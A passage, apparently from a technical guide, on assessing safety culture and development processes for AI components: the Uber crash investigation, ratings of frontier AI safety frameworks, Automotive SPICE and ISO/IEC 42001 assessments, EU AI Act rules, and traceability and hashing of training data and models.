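Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. If a sensor places something 6 metres to the left and, half a second later, 5.3 metres to the left, the change in position shows that it is approaching at 1.4 metres per second. The software could make that comparison only while the classification stayed the same, and hers kept changing. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who wasn't at a crosswalk.

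Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. When an emergency called for more than the limit, the software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber added the delay because it feared violent braking for false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. After the delay, the software would apply its maximum permitted braking only if this could still prevent the collision, so it didn't brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

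The operator was looking down until about one second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to counter inattention as contributing factors. It attributed all three factors to an inadequate safety culture. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

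Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other taking notes on the software's behaviour. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, because Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other. Each change had a practical reason, but together they left one person as almost the only protection against the software's mistakes. People are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automatic system, and they pay less attention as the system improves.

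#### What an assessor could have found

A process audit that checked Uber against its own rules could have found that managers carried out drug tests only sporadically and couldn't document how often they checked the videos from the cameras facing the operators. In the videos they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary programme prescribed dismissal for using a phone while operating a vehicle. An auditor would have had good reason to ask why Uber had kept nine of them and how many other operators nobody had checked.

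The same audit might not have flagged the removal of the second operator, since Uber had changed its protocol to require only one. Outside rules would have helped little, because Arizona didn't require developers to apply for permission to test, and ISO 26262 covers cars in series production, while this car was a prototype.

A culture review would have had a better chance here, because the reviewer could ask who had assessed the risk of removing the second operator and whether that person could have refused. The reviewer could also have compared departments. One part of Uber trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, even using motorised dummies on a closed course, while another designed software that did not include crossing there as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The reviewer could have examined the reward scheme too. The operator in the crash had received an award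 for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever watched a video of her driving.

A reviewer could also have started with Uber's past incidents. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor rear-end collisions, and the total is hard to interpret without the distance driven. But in one case an operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision, and a reviewer could have asked what Uber changed afterwards.

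Neither kind of examination would reliably have found the design fault that discarded the tracking history. A hazard analysis of pedestrians crossing mid-block, or a test with a motorised dummy, would have been a more direct way to look for it.

If the only evidence for an "inadequate safety culture" is the set of failings that led to the crash, the term names those failings without explaining them. NTSB partly avoids this problem by citing the neglected drug tests. It found no sign that the operator was impaired, so the neglected tests had nothing to do with the crash, and rules that lapsed in an unrelated area suggest a wider habit. Still, the investigators already knew about the crash. An assessor visiting in February 2018, before it happened, would have seen a company with trained operators, a phone ban, cameras in every car and a scheme for reporting colleagues.

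#### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car and installed a driver-monitoring camera. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent the supervisor a report. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

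Uber also created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams, hired experienced safety managers and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but concluded only that Uber had begun to address the deficiencies. Uber did not expect to have its full safety management system in place until 2024. By late 2019 it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. An outsider can verify these limits more easily than a change in attitudes.

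### Rating frontier AI companies

Outsiders have much less evidence when they judge the companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Their main evidence is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a company explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

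The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for one it covers moderately well and 100% for one it could hardly cover better. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

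Risk culture is one of six topics under governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The governance scores are therefore only a rough guide to what companies have written about culture:

| Company | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
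| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its competitors would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Much of the governance that companies lack therefore already exists elsewhere in the industry, unlike some technical safeguards. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Both functions matter for safety culture because an engineer with a concern needs to be able to raise it with someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

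There are reasons to be cautious about the ranking. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came second for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Other raters also reach different results. For example, Meta scores 21% overall here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks.

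The larger limitation is that the study grades published text, so a company with careful habits but a short document will score badly, while one with an excellent document that nobody follows will score well. For example, Uber's rulebook in March 2018 banned phones, required drug tests and encouraged staff to report violations, and a grader who had only the rulebook would have had to give it some credit.

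The remedy is again to compare what a company says with what it decides, which outsiders can sometimes do. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues also found that other companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but unless it records them, outsiders can't tell whether it made the change for convenience.

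Most of the evidence that would reveal a company's culture stays inside the company, including whether anyone objected to a release and what happened to them afterwards. The law now gives the frameworks more weight, but that does not necessarily make companies more candid in them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company worried about such fines could improve its conduct, or it could weaken its commitments with phrases such as "may consider".

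## Rating and certifying development processes

A carmaker choosing between two suppliers of the traffic-sign camera can't spend months studying how each one works. It can ask for a capability level, which rates how reliably an organisation carries out a defined process, or for a certificate that the supplier runs a proper management system. Either one summarises many records and interviews in a page or less, so the carmaker needs to know what it leaves out.

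### Capability levels

Car companies widely use Automotive SPICE, a rating scheme from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA). Assessors interview a project's staff, examine their work products and rate each process separately, so a project can rate well on testing and poorly on handling change requests.

Version 4.0 of the scheme, VDA's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023), has six levels. At level 0, a process fails to achieve its purpose. At level 1 it succeeds, though perhaps only through the extra effort of a few people. At level 2 the team also plans and monitors the work and controls its work products. At level 3 it follows a standard process that the organisation maintains for its projects. Level 4 adds statistical control, and level 5 adds continual improvement. According to VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Guidelines* (2026), most assessments in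 the car industry go no higher than level 3.

Level 1 has one attribute for assessors to rate, and each higher level adds two more. The rating scale is the one in ISO/IEC 33020, the general standard for measuring process capability:

| Rating | Achievement of the attribute |
|---|---|
| Not achieved (N) | 0 to 15% |
| Partially achieved (P) | Over 15% to 50% |
| Largely achieved (L) | Over 50% to 85% |
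| Fully achieved (F) | Over 85% to 100% |

To reach a level, a process needs at least an L for each of that level's attributes and an F for every attribute of the levels below. VDA describes a rating as a judgement, even though the scale uses percentages. An attribute at 50% gets a P and one at 51% gets an L. That difference can decide the level, but no assessor can judge a team's work to the nearest percentage point. Capability levels are unrelated to safety integrity levels, despite the similar numbers, so reaching capability level 2 doesn't make a process good enough for a SIL 2 function.

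### The machine-learning processes

Version 4.0 added four engineering processes for machine learning (MLE.1 to MLE.4) and a supporting process for managing data (SUP.11). The preview of version 4.1, VDA's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), keeps all five. The right-hand column gives invented examples for the camera.

| Process | What the team has to do | For the camera |
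|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 Requirements analysis | Specify what the model must do and what its data must contain | At least 5% of images show snow |
| MLE.2 Architecture | Choose the type of model, the software around it and the starting settings for training | A network for images, plus code that crops each sign |
| MLE.3 Training | Select training data and optimise the model until it meets the requirements | Train until the model misreads fewer than 0.2% of signs |
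| MLE.4 Model testing | Test the trained model, then the version that will run in the product, on data kept out of training | Test on a workstation, then on the camera's own chip |
| SUP.11 Data management | Collect and label data, and check their quality | Two people label each image |

MLE.1 partly replaces the detailed requirements that a learned component lacks, because a team can specify how many pictures of snow-covered signs it needs, and an assessor can count them. VDA caps the rating for the practice of specifying requirements at P if the data requirements leave out the characteristics of the data, or matters such as labelling quality.

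Training usually takes several attempts, and VDA tells assessors not to treat repeated changes to the model's architecture as a sign of failure. But a team that uses the test data to make major changes to the model can get at most a P for its approach to testing, because each round of optimisation passes some information about the test images into the model.

This limit is weaker than it sounds because it applies to only one of the seven practices in MLE.4. A team could do the other six well and still get an L for the process as a whole, which is enough for level 1, even though the camera's test score would then mean little. Assessors can mark the process down further, and should for a safety component, but the rule doesn't require it.

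### Rating one training process

Suppose assessors examine MLE.3 at the camera supplier. The team has trained a model that meets its requirements, planned the work carefully and followed the company's standard process. But it keeps the training images in a shared folder, and anyone who corrects a label overwrites the old one. Nobody has written rules for keeping versions.

The level 1 attribute is the extent to which the process achieves its purpose. The assessors find a suitable training plan, a dataset that fits it and a model that meets its targets. A few images don't link back to any data requirement, so the assessors rate the attribute at 92%, which is an F (fully achieved).

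Level 2 has one attribute for managing the work and another for managing work products. The supplier has a realistic schedule, enough computing power and trained staff, so it scores 90% for managing the work, which is another F.

The attribute for managing work products has four practices, and the shared folder's lack of named versions affects three of them. Under VDA's rules, a team without requirements for versioning and storage can't get more than a P for defining how to control its work products, and its rating for controlling them can't be higher than its rating for defining how. Reviewers also can't record which version of the dataset they checked, so reviewing is limited to a P as well. Only defining what the dataset should contain gets an L. The assessors give the attribute 45%, a P.

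They then rate the company's standard process and how well the team has put it into use:

| Level | Attribute | Achievement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process performance | 92% | F |
| 2 | Performance management | 90% | F |
| 2 | Work product management | 45% | P |
| 3 | Process definition | 90% | F |
| 3 | Process deployment | 70% | L |

The training process is at level 1, because level 2 requires at least an L for both of its attributes and work product management has a P. The average of 77% doesn't affect the level. If the team introduced version control and raised work product management to 70%, the process would reach level 2. Above 85%, it would reach level 3, since the other ratings are already high enough.

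This severity seems right for a learned component. If the camera starts misreading a sign next year, the supplier will want to know which labels the model learned from, but those labels no longer exist.

### What a level leaves out

VDA doesn't let a poor rating for one process lower the rating of another simply because the two depend on each other. This stops a single fault from counting several times. It also means a supplier could get an N (not achieved) for data management, because its labels are unreliable, and still get an F (fully achieved) for training a model on them. A carmaker that sees only the training rating could easily be misled.

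An assessment may leave out some processes. The sponsor, who is the customer or manager commissioning the assessment, agrees which ones to include. VDA recommends a basic set, such as project management and quality assurance, plus at least one set of engineering processes for systems, software, hardware or machine learning. A supplier could therefore follow the recommendation by choosing software, and earn a good profile for a camera even though nobody examined how its machine learning model was trained. The report has to list the processes covered, so the carmaker can check whether machine learning was included.

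When several teams carry out the same process in different ways, assessors rate each team and average the ratings, counting N as 0, P as 1, L as 2 and F as 3. Suppose three teams train models for roadwork signs, night-time and daytime, and get N, P and F for achieving the purpose of the process. The plain average is 1.33, which rounds to a P and leaves the process at level 0. VDA also allows weights. If these are 30%, 20% and 50%, the same ratings average 1.7, which rounds to an L, and the process reaches level 1.

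The weights may reflect how critical each part is to safety, which makes sense, but they may also reflect its share of revenue. Roadwork signs probably bring in little revenue, but a driver who misses one can hit a road worker. The report must explain the weights and give each team's own ratings, and a safety assessor should use the team ratings.

A rating also applies only to the project that the assessors examined. VDA warns against applying it to the whole company, and as a rule even to another site. In VDA's experience, a rating allows reliable conclusions about the project for 12 months, or less if the supplier reorganises or moves the work. The assessors see only a sample of the work products, so the rating depends on whether those are typical and genuine. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, used a pilot scheme for rating software companies to explore the separate question of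 whether highly rated processes lead to safer products.

### Certifying a management system

A carmaker that wants to assess a developer beyond one project can ask for a management-system certificate. The main international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to decide which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess and address the risks of its AI systems. The company must also assess how those systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists controls, for example on data quality and informing users, and the company must justify including or excluding each one. It must then audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any problems.

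Most of these requirements concern how the company makes decisions. The camera maker could decide that misreading 1% of signs is acceptable, record its reasons, get the right person's approval and monitor the results. An auditor could object if the company had skipped the risk assessment or ignored its own criteria. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for cameras, so the auditor could not use the standard to reject the 1% rate itself.

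ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, mainly by requiring competence in AI and enough time for the audit. The general standard already bars a certifier from certifying a management system it helped design, but the client still pays the certifier.

An initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, review the proposed scope and decide whether the company is ready. They might find that the camera maker has an AI policy but has never carried out an internal audit, and postpone stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff follow the system, for example by asking a data lead to show how the company handled a particular risk. The company must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate.

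Certificates last three years. Auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between certification and recertification, with the first due within 12 months of the decision to certify. These audits are shorter and cover only part of the system, but they always include topics such as internal audits, complaints and earlier failings. Auditors then carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

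Suppose the camera maker gets its certificate in February 2026 and releases a new model every month. By the first surveillance visit, it could have released 12 models that no outside auditor has looked at. The auditors might then pick two of them to check whether the company followed its release procedure, but they wouldn't test how well either model reads signs. This is why the certificate covers the organisation, and why ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put the certification mark on a product. The certificate is also limited by its scope, so one for the research office in one city doesn't cover the team that labels images in another.

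### Quality management under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Article 17 lists what the quality management system must include, in proportion to the provider's size. A functional-safety engineer would recognize much of the list, such as procedures for design control, testing, record-keeping and managing data from collection to deletion. The article also requires a plan for complying with the Act, monitoring after sale, reports to the authorities about serious incidents, and a description of who in the company is responsible for what.

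An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps with some of this but doesn't establish compliance. A company sets many of its own objectives under the ISO/IEC standard, whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that each high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286, which they put out for public comment in October 2025. Companies can work from a draft, but they get a legal presumption of compliance only from a finished standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

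Who checks the quality management system depends on the product. Under internal control, the provider checks that system and its technical documents against the Act and signs a declaration. No outside body has to approve them first, although the authorities can investigate later. Most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as software for selecting job applicants, follow this route. The other route goes through a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications.

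Cars largely fall under separate EU approval rules, so Article 17 doesn't apply directly to the traffic-sign camera. It would be different for a similar camera that stops a factory robot when somebody comes too close. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain how the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation combine for such a component. The manufacturer can choose what the notified body examines under the Machinery Regulation:

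- a sample of the product and its documents, after which the manufacturer monitors its own production;
- the manufacturer's full quality assurance system;
- each individual unit.

The full quality assurance route relies most on process evidence, but the AI Act limits that reliance. Locherer and colleagues report that the manufacturer must have an Article 17 quality management system whichever route it takes, and that the notified body also examines the technical documentation. During that examination, the notified body can get access to the datasets and the model and request more evidence, and the manufacturer may have to retrain the model as a result. A notified body therefore has powers over the robot camera that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't have.

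It is less clear which components need this treatment. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning, but Locherer and colleagues point out that neither law defines the term. The robot camera's model learns during development and stays fixed after sale. A manufacturer could argue that it no longer evolves, and a regulator could reply that its behaviour still came from learning. This determines whether a notified body must assess the camera. Even if an assessment is required, there may be too few notified bodies qualified in both AI and functional safety, and those that exist have no settled method for assessing AI components.

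The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's dates are less certain. As passed in 2024, it applied the high-risk requirements, including Article 17, to the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 17 would already bind a company selling recruitment software in December 2026 under the original dates, but not under the later ones. A provider should therefore check the current amended text.

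### Adding tests of the model

A certifier can also examine the development process and run its own tests on the model. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe such a scheme in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They developed it with the Swiss certification company CertX, drawing on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to write 139 objectives, with 260 ways of showing that a developer has met them. Some of these concern the development process, some concern documents, and others are technical methods to apply to the model.

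One objective is to define how to measure the system's performance. The developer has to choose suitable measures, give the results it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justify its choice. For the traffic-sign camera, an assessor might reject a plain error rate because it treats reading 30 as 80 the same as reading 80 as 30. Once the developer and assessor agree on a measure, software can calculate it.

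Forster and colleagues built an automated pipeline for this part. It stores versions of the code, data and model, and it retrains and retests the model whenever the code or data changes. The tests cover ordinary inputs, difficult inputs and inputs from outside the conditions the developer designed the system for. For the camera, these could be clear signs, signs in heavy rain and advertisements that look like signs. With this pipeline, the supplier with the shared folder would have had to keep versions of its images, and each monthly release would have had its own test results.

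Frequent testing can make a model look more accurate than it is, though. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions of the model, each with a true error rate of 12 in 10,000, and runs them all on the same 10,000 test images. If their errors are independent, the best version will make only about six errors, by luck. A supplier that reports this version's score will seem to have halved the error rate without improving anything. In practice the versions would share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the pipeline makes it very easy to try hundreds of versions. The certifier should keep a separate set of test images that the developer never sees, and use it sparingly.

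Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two image systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. This is reasonable evidence that the tools can handle different kinds of data. It doesn't show that the scheme would stop an unsafe model. Testing that would require giving certifiers models with known faults and counting how many they catch.

The coverage is also uneven. Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 ways of meeting them, while safety has two objectives and six ways. The largest gap in the published version is data governance, which was the camera supplier's worst problem. Requirements for it were still to come. The team started with reliability and transparency partly because those were easier to automate, and found human oversight much harder. A certifier using such a scheme still needs people to examine what the pipeline can't test,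 such as whether a factory worker would notice that the robot camera had stopped recognising people.

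## Recording how a learned component was made

The camera supplier overwrote old labels in a shared folder, so neither it nor an auditor can now find out what its model learned from. With conventional software, an engineer can often trace a wrong output back through the code to the requirement that somebody misunderstood. A neural network's weights limit such direct tracing, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers therefore need to record, as they work, which data each requirement led to, which training runs used that data, and which tests checked the results, because nobody can recover these links from the finished model.

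BSI has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies the car industry's AI standard to a component much like the traffic-sign camera. The component finds road signs in a self-driving vehicle's video.

### From a safety requirement to a dataset

The record starts with the safety requirements and the reasons for them. Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, then considers how many video frames show each sign and how much room the vehicle needs to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs, in the right place, in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres. Recording this reasoning links the requirement to the vehicle's hazard analysis and makes it easier to spot assumptions that no longer hold. A car braking at a gentle 3 m/s² needs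 about 46 metres to stop from 60 km/h but about 129 metres from 100 km/h, so a carmaker that raises the vehicle's top speed has to reconsider the 80-metre range.

Another requirement is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of such frames. But a programmer could think the sentence allows false detections in up to 99% of them, much as the reactor's programmers misread their requirement.

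Hawkins then turns the safety requirements into one the team can test: the model must have a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. The team has to record why 0.90 is enough, and doing so can expose a mistake. A model that found 93% of stop signs, with well-fitting boxes and no false alarms, would score about 0.93 and pass, even though the original requirement was 95%.

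ISO requires developers to trace data requirements to the safety requirements, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that the link should work in both directions. An assessor can then find any safety requirement that no data requirement supports, and a developer who wants to drop a batch of images can see which safety requirement depends on it.

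For example, Hawkins requires the component to cope with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every viable one. With 43 types of sign, there would be 74,304 combinations, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Many combinations probably aren't viable, such as strong sun glare in thick fog, but somebody still has to decide which ones to leave out and record why.

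ISO arranges the work on data into a life cycle. The table follows one invented concern, signs half hidden by branches, through its phases:

| Phase | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Boxes that leave out the hidden part of a sign could teach the model to misjudge signs |
| Requirements | Every box must contain the whole sign, including hidden parts |
| Design | How many half-hidden signs to collect, and on which roads |
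| Implementation | The images and their labels |
| Verification | A random sample of boxes, checked against the requirement |
| Validation | Evidence that the images suit the roads where the vehicle will drive |
| Maintenance | Corrected labels and new images, with the reasons for each change |

During collection, the team logs the place, date, drive and camera for each image, which links the image to the conditions it should represent. Hawkins uses images from German roads for a vehicle that will drive in Britain, and the record shows that the team removed signs that British roads don't have. The record also shows a remaining problem, because removing German signs doesn't add the missing British ones. Under another data requirement, the dataset must have equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, which define far more than 43.

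The labelling record shows who labelled each image, when, and under which version of the instructions. Hawkins has staff check a random sample of labels, which can find mistakes by individual labellers. The version number can also expose a flawed instruction that every labeller followed.

Next, the team lists which images it used for training, internal testing and final verification. Hawkins reserves 20% of the images of each sign type for internal tests and has people outside the development team create the verification set. The list links each test score to the images used to produce it. It should also show which drive each image came from, so that an assessor can check for near-identical frames as well as exact duplicates.

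### From a dataset to a released model

Before training, the team records the exact version of its code, the software libraries, the starting weights, the random seed and settings such as the learning rate. This record links the reviewed design to what the computer will run, and exposes cases where engineers reviewed one version of the code and trained with another. The starting weights matter here because Hawkins begins with a network from an autonomous truck. If someone later finds a fault in the truck's network, the carmaker can tell from the record that its own network may have inherited it.

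Each training run gets its own number and an entry containing the dataset version, settings, hardware, training curves and resulting model file. The entry therefore links one model to one dataset. The curves show how the model's errors fell during training, and may reveal that a run crashed halfway through and restarted from the wrong weights.

Hawkins's team trains many candidate models and keeps those that meet the requirements in internal tests. It then chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. The team has to justify that choice in the development log by explaining how each kind of error would affect the vehicle. This records how the chosen model relates to the other candidates, and can reveal a choice made more for convenience than for safety.

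The chosen model usually needs conversion before it can run on the vehicle's chip. Engineers may round its weights, so that 0.1234 becomes 0.12, or remove connections that seem to contribute little. They log each change and link the trained file to the converted one. Running the same images through both exposes errors that the conversion introduced. Without this check, the team might look for the cause of those errors in the data.

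For each test, the log needs to include the model version, the image, the output, the requirement and the pass mark. Hawkins's chosen model, 3b, keeps its score of 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, but the requirement describes fog as none, low, medium or high. Unless someone records how the two scales correspond, nobody can tell whether the result satisfies the requirement.

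The release record lists who approved which file, the conditions it was approved for and its known weaknesses. ISO requires developers to report such weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which might then rule out using the component in anything thicker than light fog. An assessor can check whether the carmaker has kept to those limits.

Retraining starts the sequence again, with a new dataset version and a recorded reason for the change. ISO's standard groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment, so the old model's approval isn't enough for the new one. An engineer who adds test images the model misread to the training data also has to remove them from the test set, and the list of splits will show whether they did.

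### EASA's tracing objectives

In aviation, many of these records correspond to objectives from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. The second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), sets out learning assurance, the planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the way a model learns from data. These objectives matter most for tracing:

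| Objective | What the developer has to document |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Requirements for the data, including their origin, labelling and path through the whole pipeline |
| DM-04 | How the team cleaned and prepared the data |
| DM-07 | Checks that the data meet their requirements, including links from each dataset back to its source |
| LM-02 | The planned type of model, learning algorithm, starting values, settings and training environment |
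| LM-05 | Training curves and performance on the validation data |
| LM-06 and IMP-04 | Changes to the model after training and their effect on its behaviour |
| LM-09 and IMP-08 | Test results for the trained model and for the converted one |
| CM-01 | Versions of the data, model and tools, with change control and archiving |

EASA's guidance on DM-07 is particularly demanding. The links must be unambiguous and include intermediate data, and the developer should show that each operation is reproducible. Suppose a program crops 52,000 images and an engineer then deletes 300 by hand. Anyone with the program can repeat the cropping, but repeating the deletions requires a list of the 300 images, preferably with the reasons for deleting them.

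For data from outside the company, EASA lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin if the developer explains how the source was managed up to that point. This is practical because someone who buys a collection of road images may never learn who drove the car that recorded them. However, a search for the source of a mistake may then go back no further than the purchase.

A more serious gap in EASA's guidance on CM-01 is that a developer could follow it and keep few records of the datasets used for rejected models. The guidance asks for version control over the collected data, the tools that transform them and the datasets used for the frozen model, the one that goes forward to the aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also finds only limited guidance on how to maintain the links between the aircraft's operating conditions,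 the narrower conditions for the learned component and the network itself. Developers choose their own methods, so an assessor may find two applicants' records hard to compare.

The objectives may change, since EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask early what documentation and audit access they will need, which is sensible because developers can't provide records they didn't keep. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2025) gives medical-device makers similar guidance, covering data versioning and traceability from planning until the data are no longer used.

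### Following a misread sign back

A hypothetical failure of Hawkins's component shows how the links work together. In a verification image, a branch hides the right half of a stop sign. The component should draw a box around the whole sign, but draws it around only the visible half. Because the box contains only that half, the component misclassifies the sign as "no entry", which is also red and white.

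The test log identifies the image and the converted model file. The conversion record shows that this file was made from model 3b. The unconverted model makes the same mistake on a workstation, so the conversion did not cause it. Model 3b came from training run 118, which used version 7 of the dataset.

In version 7, an engineer finds 240 stop signs that are at least half hidden, and in 90 of them the box covers only the visible part. All 90 belong to a batch that labellers completed in March under version 2 of their instructions, which told them to draw a tight box around the sign. Version 3 told them to include hidden parts, but nobody went back to the March batch. The team now knows which labels to correct and where its procedure failed. One missing record could have stopped the search much earlier:

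| Missing record | Where the search stops | What the team can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Model version in the test log | The failed test | Which candidate model misread the sign |
| Link from the converted file to the trained one | The vehicle's chip | Whether the conversion caused the error |
| Dataset version in the run's entry | Run 118 | Which labels the model learned from |
| Instruction version in the labelling record | The 90 boxes | Whether labellers ignored a good instruction or followed a bad one |

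Recording which version of the instructions labellers used helps the company choose a remedy for labelling errors. If a few labellers ignored a good instruction, the company can retrain them and check their other work. If everyone followed a bad one, it has to check every image labelled under that instruction.

Even a complete record can identify only a likely cause. Training combines the influence of all the images, so the 90 bad boxes may have little to do with this failure, and the training images may instead have included too few branches. To find out, the team can correct the boxes, keep everything else the same, retrain several times and see whether the error disappears. It can do this only if it still has the old dataset, code and settings.

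### Making the record hard to alter

An engineer under pressure could change the dataset version in run 118's entry in a few seconds. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, makes this kind of change easier to detect. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters. Changing a single label in the dataset produces a completely different code, so if the run's entry contains the dataset's hash, anyone can later check that they have the same dataset. The hash can't show that the labels were right. Someone who controls both the dataset and the entry can also replace both, so the company should give an outside party a copy of the hash.

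Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that links each safety claim to a hash of the model and records the measurement, the test conditions and the location of the test log. Software can then block the release of a model whose claims don't satisfy a set policy. In Zhao's example, though, the hash covers only the model, and the log is identified only by its storage address, so someone could rewrite the log without changing the claim. Adding a hash of the log would expose the change.

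A digital signature also links the model to an identity. The release manager signs the model's hash with a private key, and the vehicle checks the signature before it loads the model. This proves that someone with the key signed this exact file, but not that the manager read the test report or that nobody had stolen the key.

A signature doesn't show how the model was made either. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, addresses this with build provenance, a record of which system produced a file, from which inputs and with which settings. At build level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted service creates and signs it, so the developer doesn't write it by hand. At level 3, the service also prevents the jobs it runs from accessing its signing key.

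For a learned component, the training job takes the place of the software build. If the service is trustworthy, the provenance it generates is good evidence that this job produced this model. But even level 3 doesn't require a complete list of what the job fetched while it ran, so a dataset the code downloaded could be missing. Provenance also doesn't show that the data suited the task or that the training software worked correctly.

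A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a component, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions and suppliers. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. If the truck's network turns out to have a fault, carmakers can search their lists for that network. But the list is only the supplier's declaration. A signature can prove who issued the list but not that it is complete, and a supplier can't list an AI model that its labelling firm secretly used to draft the labels.

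### Repeating the training

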